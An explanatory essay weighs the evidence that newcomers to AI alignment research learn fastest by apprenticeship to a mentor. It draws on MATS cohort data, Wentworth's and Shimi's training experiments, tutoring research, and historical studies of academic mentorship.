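# Learning alignment research by apprenticeship to a senior researcher

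## What the advice claims and how a mentor could speed learning

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than today's. Much of it is experimental. Researchers train or probe language models, look for deception and other unwanted behaviour, and test ways to reduce it. Some of it is mathematical or conceptual. The field is young, and parts of it are preparadigmatic, meaning researchers have not yet agreed on the central problems, the methods or what would count as success.

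A newcomer must therefore learn skills and judgment as well as facts. They must learn to write and debug code, read papers critically and design experiments that can distinguish between two explanations. They also need research taste, the judgment that guides open-ended decisions such as which problem to choose, which odd result to pursue and when to stop. Established researchers often advise newcomers to learn all this by apprenticeship, which means doing research under a mentor, an experienced researcher who demonstrates the work, helps shape the problem and gives regular feedback.

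MATS, a research fellowship that began in late 2021, puts the advice into practice. In its guide for applicants, MATS (2026), it says it has supported over 500 researchers with more than 100 mentors. Its *Frequently asked questions* describe the current format. A participant, or fellow, joins a "stream", a research agenda that one or more mentors lead, and works 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London. The fellow and mentor agree on a project's scope in the early weeks, then meet for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. MATS research managers also meet most fellows weekly to track progress and clear obstacles. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a closing symposium. About three quarters continue for another 6 to 12 months, with more autonomy.

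### Three claims in one piece of advice

"Find a mentor" can mean that a mentor helps, that a mentor is the fastest route to competence, or that nobody becomes competent without one. These claims need different evidence. The first is true if newcomers become better researchers with a mentor than they would have without one. The second also requires that they learn more than they would by spending the same months any other way, such as studying alone, working with peers or taking an engineering job. The third is the easiest to refute, since one capable researcher who learned without a mentor is enough.

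Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings. He has supervised about 50 junior researchers. He says a mentor is perhaps the biggest accelerator of research taste, and thinks imitating one is by far the fastest way to begin acquiring the skills that are slower to learn. He does not think a mentor is necessary, and told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that people without one can start with unambitious projects, such as small improvements to existing papers.

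In *The Apprentice Experiment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) argues that for some skills a mentor only saves time, because a newcomer could also learn them in other ways. For others, mostly skills that the mentor does not notice or cannot explain, he calls one-on-one mentorship "basically the only channel". He therefore claims that mentorship is necessary for learning particular skills, but not that it is necessary for becoming a researcher.

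Ryan Kidd, the co-founder and chief executive of MATS, comes closest to the general claim. He writes that producing a researcher "often requires apprenticeship (including illegible knowledge transfer)" with a scarce group of mentors. This allows for exceptions, and Kidd has a stake in the claim because MATS exists to arrange apprenticeships. MATS makes a weaker claim in its answers to applicants. It says fellows develop by working with a mentor, interacting with other fellows and getting help from research managers, so the mentor is one of several influences.

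### Slow feedback

The argument for apprenticeship starts from feedback loops. A feedback loop is the cycle of making a decision and learning whether it was good, and its length limits how fast a skill improves. Nanda sorts research skills accordingly:

| Time until the researcher finds out | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiment code; interpreting a single experiment |
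| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding whether to continue or change direction; rejecting a bad idea without first trying it |
| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

In *Research Taste Exercises*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2021) also says that testing an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets feedback on their taste only a few times a year.

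Feedback in alignment can be unreliable as well as slow. An experimenter can learn within weeks whether a new technique beats the standard one on today's models, but not whether it will make a far more powerful system safe. Wentworth singles out the lack of good feedback loops as a reason alignment is hard. Kidd notes that researchers cannot directly observe reductions in existential risk in the near term, and that the available proxies may badly mislead them. A mentor's opinion is therefore worth more, because researchers have little else to go on, but also less reliable, because the mentor formed their taste on the same thin evidence.

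Whether the slow skills matter most depends on career stage. Nanda regards the ability to find great ideas and carry them through as rare and very valuable. But he also reports that weak engineering is among the most common reasons his team turns down otherwise promising researchers, and he tells beginners to leave taste for later and borrow a problem from someone else. Slow feedback explains why good researchers take years to develop, but it explains less well what holds a beginner back in the first month.

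### What a mentor's judgment adds

Nanda compares learning from a mentor to supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples labeled with the right answer. Learning alone is more like reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a reward and has to work out which of its actions earned it. This is slow for a researcher, who may make decisions for weeks before getting one ambiguous result. A mentor provides "supervised data" because they can immediately say whether to run experiment A or experiment B, and explain why.

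His exercises are meant to help the newcomer learn more from each answer. Before a meeting, the newcomer writes down their questions and predicts the mentor's replies. When a reply differs from the prediction, they ask what the mentor noticed that they missed, then restate the reasoning in their own words until the mentor has no more corrections.

Supplying such answers is only one of the things Nanda says a mentor does. A mentor also suggests a first problem, helps choose between experiments, pushes the newcomer to drop a failing direction, points to relevant papers, looks for flaws in the results, guides the write-up, provides accountability and later vouches for the newcomer to employers. They may also name skills the newcomer did not know existed. Much of this helps the project or the career whether or not the newcomer learns anything. For instance, a beginner who is assigned a problem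 doesn't need the hardest skill, which is choosing one.

The same is true of Nanda's defence of short meetings. He meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week. He considers this enough because, as he told 80,000 Hours, he can quickly apply a sense of priorities that the fellows would find hard to replicate. That explains well why the current project goes better. But how well a fellow would choose alone on the next project depends on what they do with the advice, and they can finish a good paper without ever trying to predict or question it.

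### Twenty ideas in an hour

Olah's first exercise is the most direct application of the supervised-data argument. A researcher writes a list of research ideas, has a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10, reflects on the ratings, and then discusses the disagreements. Olah presents this as a way to get orders of magnitude more feedback, at lower quality.

Suppose a newcomer scores 20 project ideas, and a mentor who has not seen the scores rates the same ideas in an hour. They differ widely on five and spend a second hour discussing those. The newcomer leaves with 20 ratings and five explanations, whereas testing one idea a month would take 20 months. But the tests would produce actual results, while the mentor's ratings are only predictions. Testing would also teach coding and experimental design, which rating ideas does not. Still, a failed test may not mean the idea was bad, because a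 beginner can execute a good idea badly.

The value of the hour depends on how often the mentor is right. Suppose that half the ideas are good, reduce each rating to a yes or a no, and let the mentor be right with probability *q* on good and bad ideas alike. By a standard result in information theory, one verdict then carries a fraction 1 − H(*q*) of the information in an error-free test, where H(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*). If the mentor is right 80% of the time, that fraction is 0.28, and 20 verdicts carry as much information as five or six error-free tests. At 60%, 20 verdicts carry a little over half the information of one such test, and at 50% they carry none.

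Getting the equivalent of half a test from an hour's work is still much faster than running one test a month, but this calculation assumes that the mentor's errors are independent. A mentor with a prejudice against theory will underrate every theoretical idea on the list, and the newcomer will only learn the same prejudice from more ratings. A newcomer who learns to imitate the mentor perfectly will also make errors at the same rate, and needs real results to do better.

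The AI researcher Christian Szegedy told Olah that most of his research mistakes came from heeding criticism from respected mentors, and that most of his best work came from ideas everybody at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since researchers who ignored good advice and got nowhere rarely tell their stories.

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to predict which of two competing methods would win on more benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per judgment, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Counting only the best performer on each topic, chosen with hindsight, raised the figure to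 60%. The specialists also showed little shared taste. Individuals sided with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

The result is sobering, but it rests on only 45 pairs, so the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way. The pairs also came from published conference papers, so somebody had already thrown out the hopeless ideas. A mentor reviewing a beginner's list has the easier job of spotting ideas that others have already tried, that no experiment could settle, or that would take a year.

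Safety research often has no result to check a prediction against, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured agreement between researchers instead. Ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, their preferences matched those of other researchers 53% of the time. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49% afterward, but agreement was 68% when only judgments held with strong confidence were counted. It reached an estimated 77% in the final benchmark of 92 proposal pairs, which also required a score gap of at least two points on a five-point scale.

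Agreement between raters doesn't show that they are right, and these raters had between six months and four years of experience, so senior mentors might do better. Even so, the pattern suggests refining Olah's exercise by having the newcomer ask how sure the mentor is of each rating and learn mainly from confident verdicts and wide gaps. The newcomer may learn little from a middling score given in a hurry.

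Software is beginning to rival people at this part of the job. A language model that Wen and colleagues fine-tuned on past results and equipped to search the literature picked the winner in 64.4% of the pairs on which the specialists did no better than chance. People still do better on safety proposals, where the best model that Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026 scored 60%.

### Skills that resist explanation

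Ratings and reasons cover only what a mentor can put into words. Wentworth argues that many key research skills are "illegible", or tacit, meaning they are so ingrained that the people who have them would not think to mention them. Students learn such skills through exposure. The teacher demonstrates, the student tries, and the teacher responds, "ideally on a day-to-day basis".

He therefore separates what a mentor helps a student learn faster from what only a mentor can pass on. The first group covers everything that a textbook or a project could also teach. A textbook has room to warn against only the most common mistakes, so someone learning alone may be stuck for a long time before seeing what went wrong. A mentor spots the mistake as it happens, names the general pattern and shows the student how to get past it. But a mentor should not always step in, because a student who is always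 rescued never learns to notice trouble unaided. The second group covers skills that the mentor does not notice or cannot explain. The student watches and imitates the mentor, and may pick up these skills even though neither of them could describe them.

Wentworth also argues for training people rather than looking for those who already have the skills. As a made-up example, if one person in ten has each of five unrelated skills, a recruiter must test about 100,000 people to find one who has all five. But the time needed to teach the skills grows only in proportion to their number. This argument supports training of any kind, and the case for apprenticeship in particular depends on tacit skill.

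It is easy to accept that tacit skills exist, but harder to accept that they can be learned only through apprenticeship. Wentworth once ran an apprenticeship whose practice loop, he later judged, never got properly going. He discovered late on that his apprentice lacked the habit of working with prototypical examples, which means keeping a typical concrete case in mind while handling an abstract idea. He had not realised how much depended on this habit, and once he did, he made it an exercise for other students. Working closely with an apprentice had revealed the skill, but it could then be taught without an apprenticeship. Nanda also publishes recordings of himself doing research, which let strangers watch him work, although viewers get no feedback on their own attempts from a recording.

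### The two-sigma result

Wentworth writes that one-on-one tutoring works about two standard deviations better than anything else, and he expects an apprenticeship to have the same advantage. A gain of two standard deviations, or two sigmas, would lift an average student from the 50th to the 98th percentile. The two-sigma figure comes from "The 2 Sigma Problem", a 1984 essay by the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom.

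Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) traces the evidence for Bloom's two-sigma claim to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. They randomly assigned schoolchildren to ordinary class teaching, class teaching with extra tests and corrective feedback, or tutoring. The lessons lasted three weeks and covered probability or cartography, which the children had not studied before. The tutored children beat the ordinary classes by two standard deviations on a narrow test of that material. But they had also received the extra tests and feedback, and the classes that got those without tutors gained about 1.1 standard deviations. Roughly half of the effect therefore came from the tests and feedback rather than one-on-one attention. The tutors had also had special training, and their pupils got about an hour more instruction each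 week.

Other reviews put the effect of tutoring far lower than Bloom did. A 1982 review of 65 studies found an average of 0.33 standard deviations. A 2020 review of 96 studies found 0.37, and none of its studies reached two. The peer-reviewed version of the 2020 review, which Matthew Steinberg cites in Education Next's *To Address Pandemic Learning Loss, Evidence Points to Tutoring*, covers 89 randomised trials and found 0.29, which would move an average pupil to about the 61st percentile. That is still more than smaller classes (0.13 to 0.20) or summer school (0.08 to 0.09) achieve, so tutoring remains among the more effective interventions, though its effect is about a seventh of what Bloom reported.

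Even the 0.29 figure does not carry over to research. Unlike a tutor in probability, who knows the answers, a research mentor is guessing about questions nobody has settled, though with more experience than the student. The trials also measured children's progress on school material, while a newcomer to alignment is an adult whose progress no standard test measures. The half of Bloom's effect that came from frequent testing with correction seems most likely to carry over, because predicting a mentor's answer and then hearing it is a test with correction, though in research the correction is only as good as the mentor's answers.

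### An hour or two a week

In Wentworth's account, learning tacit skill takes daily exposure, but MATS promises an hour a week with a mentor. Over 12 weeks, that is 12 hours of meetings, or 2.5% of 480 hours of work. Evidence from tutoring gives some reason to worry about so little contact. Education Next describes an evaluation of private tutoring in four American school districts, where pupils averaged half an hour a week and often shared the tutor with several others. Pupils made gains in only one district, of 0.06 standard deviations. The comparison is loose, since a MATS fellow spends the rest of the week on the project the mentor is guiding.

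A weekly meeting suits the supervised-data argument. Decisions about direction come up every few days, the fellow can save them for the meeting, and a mentor can answer ten of them in an hour. A weekly meeting works much less well for teaching tacit skill. The mentor sees only results that the fellow has selected and tidied, not how the fellow debugs, reads a plot or decides to try something else. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he often does not read his fellows' code. The fellow hears the mentor's conclusions but rarely sees how the mentor reaches them.

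Fellows at MATS have most of their day-to-day contact with people other than their mentors. MATS says that in the stream led by Anthropic researchers, fellows meet their mentors weekly, and on some projects the fellows also meet daily without a mentor. MATS encourages fellows to attend in person because so much of the programme consists of daily interaction with the cohort and the wider safety community. Peers can teach each other plenty of tacit skill, especially in coding and running experiments, where some will be well ahead of others. They are less likely to have the mentor's judgment about problems and research directions. Fellows learn that judgment mainly from what the mentor manages to put into words during the weekly hour.

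## What apprenticeships have produced so far

In 2021 Wentworth took on a single apprentice, outside any programme, to try working more closely than a weekly meeting allows. The apprentice, Aysajan, taught at a Canadian business school, had a doctorate in operations research, and had asked on the forum LessWrong whether anyone would take him on. Wentworth had planned to screen applicants for basic technical skill and then pick one at random, because training an obviously exceptional person would have taught him little about training. He acknowledged in *The Apprentice Experiment* that someone who publicly asks for an apprenticeship already has unusual initiative.

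Aysajan was to spend a few months on hard problems mostly outside alignment, because Wentworth thought alignment was a difficult field to practise in. In the first weeks they applied a chapter of a probability textbook to new settings, modelled a change in India's farm subsidies, did writing exercises and listed hard problems that Aysajan might pursue. Wentworth decided not to measure the results, because he thought any proxy would miss what he cared about and expected success to be "quite obvious" if the project went as well as he hoped.

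In September 2022 he partly blamed the failure to get this practice going on the freedom he had given Aysajan in choosing problems. He thought he should have assigned problems at first and left the skill of choosing them for later. He had also come to favour small teams over a single apprentice, because he found that about three people working full-time on the same problems in the same room stayed far more focused for the same amount of his attention.

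This is one case, and only the mentor judged it. Without a measure of Aysajan's skill before and after, nobody can tell whether he learned more than he would have alone. But the case counts against the idea that access to an experienced researcher is enough. Wentworth had a motivated, well-educated apprentice and a theory of how to teach him, and by his own account he still taught things in the wrong order. Wentworth also learned a good deal, and about half the exercises he later used at MATS were ones he had tried with Aysajan.

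### Teams of three and drills for named skills

Wentworth applied these lessons in summer 2022, in a cohort that MATS describes as its first full-scale programme, with 31 fellows and 7 mentors. As he explains in *MATS Models* (2022), he put his fellows in teams of three: a theorist, an experimentalist and a "distillitator". The distillitator draws out the others' ideas by asking for examples and restating what they say, then writes up the work. Few people are good at all three jobs, and in a larger group somebody usually ends up watching.

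Wentworth also turned the skills he could name into drills. In one, a fellow reads the summary of an unfamiliar paper and invents a concrete example after every sentence, while a partner complains that the examples are too vague. In another, fellows estimate how long a program will take to run, then run it. In a third, they design quick experiments that reveal a lot about a system, instead of answering a single yes-or-no question. The runtime drill needs no mentor, because running the program gives the answer. The experiment-design drill worked only because Wentworth personally told each group how good its ideas were, and he thought he still had to make the standards for judging ideas more explicit.

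Fellows said they got a lot from doing each drill once, but Wentworth did not know how often they should repeat the drills or whether the skills would last. Training took three weeks of a three-month programme. He estimated that producing researchers with his own range of skills would take "more like a year", mainly for technical study and for practice on problems that everyone else has failed to solve. He had spent at least a month on each of five such problems. His estimate of a year is a guess based on experience with much shorter training.

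Wentworth argues that newcomers to alignment need guidance because most of them waste years on minor subproblems or dead ends. To prevent this, he had about 15 fellows list alignment strategies, the ways each one fails, possible repairs and the ways those fail too, until the same obstacles kept coming up. As evidence for the method, he cites the researcher Paul Christiano, who had spent years on approaches that Wentworth considers dead ends. After taking up a similar method, Christiano arrived within months at ontology identification, roughly the problem of matching an AI's internal concepts to human ones. But Wentworth works on essentially the same problem, so he is counting agreement with himself as success. The example is also better evidence for the method than for having a mentor.

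*Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* is a participant's day-by-day account of Wentworth's next course, six weeks of online workshops. Several exercises gave the participant good ideas, but the main exercise on running experiments was too hard to get far with. The participant found Wentworth's feedback on everyone's plans useful mostly for the interesting things he happened to say, and thought that reading many of his posts could provide the same value. Wentworth replied that many of the exercises had probably needed more time. He added that a workshop he had run before went wrong with this cohort because the members needed different things from it.

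Thomas Larsen, a fellow in Wentworth's summer 2022 stream, gives a far more favourable verdict. In a testimonial on the MATS homepage, he says the programme helped him improve more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. Without it, he says, he would have been teaching himself infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, because he liked mathematics and had no view of his own about which parts of alignment mattered. His estimate therefore compares MATS with solo study that lacked a clear purpose, and a well-planned year alone might have narrowed the gap. It is also one person's recollection, which MATS chose to publish. Still, it suggests that a newcomer can save a lot of time by learning early what is worth studying.

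### The winter 2023–24 cohort

The most detailed published record of a whole cohort is almost three years old. In winter 2023–24, 63 fellows took part in a ten-week research phase, and MATS surveyed them at the start and the end. Mentors spent a median of two hours a week communicating with each fellow. Fellows rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. Half of the others, or about 31% of the cohort, chose their peers.

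The quality of mentoring varied widely. One fellow had a mentor who read updates daily and sent ideas several times a week. Another, whose mentor was remote, met with them once a week for 20 to 30 minutes towards the end, and did the project mostly alone with help from other people. A third wrote that their research would have been far less valuable without their mentor's advice on directions.

Fellows also rated their own abilities on a ten-point scale at the start and the end.

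| Ability | What the fellow rated | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Understanding of the major alignment organisations' agendas | 1.93 |
| Depth | Technical skill in their own research area | 1.53 |
| Research taste | Ability to steer a research direction independently | 1.35 |
| Theory of change | Understanding of AI risk and of how to plan research that reduces it | 1.25 |

Fellows' taste, the skill that apprenticeship is supposed to teach, rose about 30% less than their breadth, which they could also gain from seminars, reading and conversation. On the taste scale, a 5 meant noticing when one is stuck but not always knowing what to try next, and an 8 meant usually finding fruitful directions unaided. The average gain was a little under half the difference between a 5 and an 8.

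The figures give no evidence that ten weeks with a mentor improves taste more than knowledge of the field, but the gap may not mean that mentorship teaches taste poorly. A one-point gain in taste may be harder to achieve than a one-point gain in breadth, and ten weeks is a short time to learn a skill when feedback takes months. Fellows who discover how hard it is to choose a research direction may also rate themselves lower even as they improve.

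Mentors also rated their fellows, but only once, halfway through, so their scores (7.2 for taste, 7.4 for depth) cannot show improvement. They judged that 77% of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year, and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team. These were forecasts, and the mentors had picked the fellows themselves. MATS later followed up with the 36 fellows who stayed for a four-month extension, and 75% had published something, counting forum posts and code as well as papers. Those fellows had passed a second round of selection, based partly on their mentors' endorsements.

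### Where the alumni went

More recent figures cover careers and output, not skills. In its call for applications for summer 2026, MATS reported 446 fellows and more than 150 papers, and said around 10% of alumni had co-founded AI safety start-ups. Later in the year, its homepage listed 527 researchers and more than 200 papers. In both places, MATS said about 80% of alumni were working in AI safety or security.

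Alumni credit contacts and resources as well as their mentors' research advice. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says on the MATS homepage that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He says the programme let the founders get to know one another and watch each other's research before committing to anything. Dan Valentine, now at Anthropic, praises his mentor's advice on research direction, but also thanks him for introductions and for access to models and computing budget. MATS says that, years later, alumni say the connections they made with peers had the largest impact on them.

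### What the selection process hides

MATS admitted 15% of 429 applicants in winter 2023–24, and mentors chose their own fellows, often with demanding tests. Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open research problem, then put 30 of them through a training phase and kept 10. On a general programming test, 40% of the admitted fellows who took it got a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants. MATS said it would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. But people who pass such tests would probably have done well anyway, so their later success is partly due to selection rather than to the programme.

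In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes and found that none had published any comparison group. She counts MATS among the most transparent, but only 46% of alumni answered the survey behind its main claims about impact. In that survey, 78% thought it at least possible that they would not have produced their publication without MATS, a figure that combines strong and weak convictions. Roughly a third of surveyed alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters argues that these people are the most likely to have entered alignment research on their own.

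Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Eighteen months after the decision, she would check who works full-time on AI safety and who has published, much of which is public information. If selectors cannot reliably tell the two groups apart, the programme probably caused any later difference between them. There is some reason to think selectors can't. She cites a senior researcher who reviewed his early ratings of 60 junior researchers and found that he had first judged the two strongest "somewhat above average" and "below average".

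The main obstacle is sample size. If 80% of admitted fellows and 60% of near misses ended up in the field, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, by the usual rule of thumb. For a 10-point difference, it would need nearly 300 in each group. A single cohort has too few people near the cut-off, so Thomas-Walters suggests pooling several programmes. MATS is harder to study this way because each mentor applies a different standard and there is no single cut-off score. Some rejected applicants will also find a mentor elsewhere, which would make MATS look less useful than it is.

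Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters and her commenters that MATS aims to help people enter the field sooner, so it can be useful even to those who would have entered anyway. He opposed admitting fellows by lottery because mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing whom they work with. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design uses past decisions and needs no lottery. Kidd also said an updated impact analysis was under way.

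Even a perfect near-miss study would measure the combined effect of the mentor, the peers, the stipend, the computing budget and the name on the CV. To isolate the mentor's effect, MATS would have to vary only the mentoring, for instance by randomly assigning extra mentor hours among fellows it had already admitted. Testing the original advice requires a still narrower comparison, between working with a mentor and working alone. When MATS asked the winter fellows what they would otherwise have been doing, only 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor. Others said they would have had jobs in technology or taken classes, and 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor anyway.

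### When Germany expelled its mathematicians

Research on other sciences comes closer to showing cause and effect. In April 1933 the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most German professors. By the end of 1934 the universities had lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors. Göttingen lost 10 of 17 and the University of Berlin lost 5 of 13. Of the 33 mathematics departments, 15 lost nobody.

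Strong students choose strong departments, which normally makes it hard to tell how much the department contributed to their results. But students did not choose to lose their professors, so *Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) could compare how students' results changed in departments that had expulsions with how they changed elsewhere over the same years. It used data on 690 people who earned doctorates in mathematics between 1923 and 1938, and measured a department's quality by the citations to its professors' earlier papers. The table gives the estimated effects of a one-standard-deviation increase in quality, a typical difference between departments.

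| Outcome | Average student | Effect of higher faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in later life | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Number of lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These large effects could partly reflect the disruption of losing a supervisor midway. But some departments lost below-average professors, so their measured quality rose despite the disruption, which helps to separate the effect of department quality from that of losing a supervisor.

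A bigger limit here is that Waldinger measured the average quality of a whole department. A student in a depleted department lost seminars, contacts and influential referees as well as teaching. Times Higher Education's *A lesson from history* (2010) reported his finding that the expulsions did most harm to students of highly cited professors, which suggests that the individual supervisor mattered. In a companion study, *Peer Effects in Science*, Waldinger found that the quality of local colleagues made no difference to the output of established professors. He concluded that a department matters much more to young researchers, who do not yet have a professional network outside it. That fits the advice to newcomers, though it suggests that they gain contacts as well as skill.

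### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, used a much larger sample: 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics who published between 1960 and 2017. They grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, productivity, number of students and university rank. In each group, one mentor later won a scientific prize. Of that mentor's students, they included only those who had graduated before the prize, so its prestige could not have attracted them. They reasoned that mentors with equal reputations attract equally able students, and that any later difference between the students reflects something the future prizewinner taught.

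The students of future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. Once the analysis adjusted for other differences between mentors and between students, the ratios fell to 2.1 and 1.4. Even these lower figures may be too high if students could sense a quality in the mentor that the 11 measures missed. They may also be too low, because the adjustments included the students' citations and co-authors, which a good mentor might have improved.

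The two groups of students started out much alike. They got first jobs at universities of similar rank, and a sample of them showed no difference in IQ. For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students had weaker records, averaging 28 citations a year against the other group's 37. They pulled ahead only after that. If mentoring in alignment takes as long to show benefits, a follow-up at 18 months could miss them or even find an apparent harm.

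Uzzi's explanation is that mentors pass on tacit knowledge. According to Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, he thinks they do this best face to face. The data cover careers and publications, so they are consistent with his explanation but don't test it. Every student in his study and in Waldinger's had a supervisor, usually for years, and both studies compared better supervisors with worse ones. The results are therefore good evidence that it matters whom a newcomer learns from, but only indirect evidence that a newcomer needs a mentor at all.

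Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote few papers with them. In their model, the odds of winning a prize were almost 80% lower for a protégé who wrote every paper with the mentor than for one who wrote none with them. They conclude that protégés benefit most from mentorship when they set their own course. But the most able protégés are also best equipped to find their own topics, so ability may explain some of the link between independence and success.

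## The case for learning and exploring alone

The protégés who did best in Ma and colleagues' data had moved away from their mentor's topics, but all of them had a mentor first. Some alignment researchers, including Wentworth, think newcomers should choose their own direction much sooner through independent research, with no supervisor or employer setting or reviewing that direction. Wentworth also thinks, however, that some skills can be learned almost only from a mentor.

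### When the mentor may be wrong

Wentworth made his case in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide he wrote while living on grants and setting his own agenda. He thinks alignment is so preparadigmatic that researchers don't even have the right way to frame its problems, and concludes that the field needs people "who aren't committed to the strategies of existing senior researchers and organizations". An apprentice starts with that commitment, because the mentor's view of the field shapes which problem the apprentice works on and what counts as progress.

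In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), Wentworth gives a reason to expect established researchers to err in the same direction. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She correctly sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. He gets modest results, so he keeps going and funders keep paying him. After many such cases, most of the people left in the field work on easy problems, whether or not they matter. Wentworth calls this "streetlighting", after the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

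Wentworth does not extend the argument to mentors, but mentors come from the people who stayed in the field. If he is right, a newcomer who adopts a typical mentor's taste will learn to prefer easy problems, and won't be able to tell from the mentor's long list of publications. But the same pressure acts on people who work alone. Wentworth's Alice and Bob could have come through MATS or lived on a short grant, and a funder who wants results will stop paying a lone researcher who has none.

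The premise is also disputed. In a later LessWrong review of the essay, one user objected that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because researchers should prioritize problems they can make progress on.

Wentworth himself gives the best reply to the case for working alone. In *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), he guessed that most newcomers take about five years to get from their first bad idea to potentially useful work. He estimated that three quarters of those from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI, and his own first idea was also a common one.

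Wentworth calls using AI to do alignment research a "bad" idea, but other experienced researchers disagree, and by 2023 OpenAI was openly planning to do it. A newcomer working under Wentworth would have learned to discard an idea that a mentor at OpenAI might have assigned. Either mentor could save the newcomer years, but only if that mentor is right.

Wentworth's "very tentative" impression was that his summer 2022 training had saved the median participant about three of the five years. He says he gave his fellows minimal feedback on their ideas so that they would not get used to deferring to him. He prefers that newcomers criticise plans with their peers, whose judgment they will readily question, until they can find the flaws in their own.

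The exception was three days in which the fellows practised predicting what Wentworth, and then the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, would say about an idea. Wentworth presented this as modelling another person's views while keeping them separate from one's own. He thinks it worked, because one participant responded to his objection by saying he had predicted it, and evidently still disagreed. If the three years are real, they are evidence for well-designed practice among peers at least as much as for a mentor's corrections, and someone working in isolation would have neither.

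The statistician Radford Neal raised a related worry in the comments. Suppose a mentor dismisses each of a newcomer's ideas with a reason. One of those reasons may be wrong, and the field may need somebody who can see that. Neal thought a newcomer would find it easier to challenge a dismissal in a paper than one from a mentor in conversation. Wentworth answered that he was not proposing that kind of mentoring, but a mentor who rates a newcomer's list of ideas is doing something close to it.

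By 2024 Wentworth had lost much of his faith in training. He wrote that he had tried it and now thought nothing could replace years of technical study, and he wanted the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist. Even his 2021 guide was mainly for readers with roughly graduate-level technical skills. So the independent researcher he has in mind has already spent years learning, usually from teachers, and lacks only a supervisor in alignment.

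### Too few ideas

Even if mentors are right as often as anyone else, apprenticeship could lead many researchers to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten approaches to alignment each have an independent 10% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If ten researchers all adopt one mentor's approach, they may carry it out better, but they would have to raise its chance of working from 10% to about 65% to do as well.

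Working alone does not guarantee variety either, because many newcomers begin with the same idea. In his guide, Wentworth quotes fellow alignment researcher Adam Shimi, who remarked that people who look for a direction nobody has tried usually end up choosing the most obvious one. Wentworth recommends using knowledge that others in the field lack. He draws on systems biology, economics, statistical mechanics and chaos theory.

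In 2022 Shimi tried to produce variety by running Refine, a three-month London programme at Conjecture, an AI safety company. He thought existing programmes put newcomers to work on established research directions, while people who started alone could hardly get feedback. He explained in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* that researchers mostly get feedback by asking other researchers, and newcomers usually don't know any.

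Refine offered participants housing, travel and about $3,000 a month. Shimi planned for them to spend the first month on the assumptions behind existing approaches and the next two coming up with their own ideas, testing them, and keeping or discarding them. He gave them feedback, but they had no assigned mentors and did not have to work on his ideas or Conjecture's.

Shimi wanted Refine to produce new researchers with "their own radically different agendas". In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), he scored it zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established ones, and a third was still developing an idea. The fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth wanted more training before working on alignment. Shimi still saw benefits. The group published about 25 posts on the Alignment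 Forum, a site for technical discussion, and all five said Refine had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

He blamed the failure on how he had run the programme. He had advertised on websites and chat groups that people in the field already used, so he got similar applicants and had no chance of finding, say, a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant also fell short on at least one trait he thought independent work required, such as generating ideas or tolerating its emotional and financial strain.

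Five people are too few to settle much. If each participant had a one in five chance of producing a new agenda, a group of five would still produce none about a third of the time. Three months may also be too short for anyone to build an agenda. But Refine shows that taking away the mentor's agenda is not enough to make newcomers original.

Shimi ended the programme after one cohort, partly because he had come to doubt its goal. He wrote that training people to find new directions leaves the hard question of how to solve alignment to the next generation.

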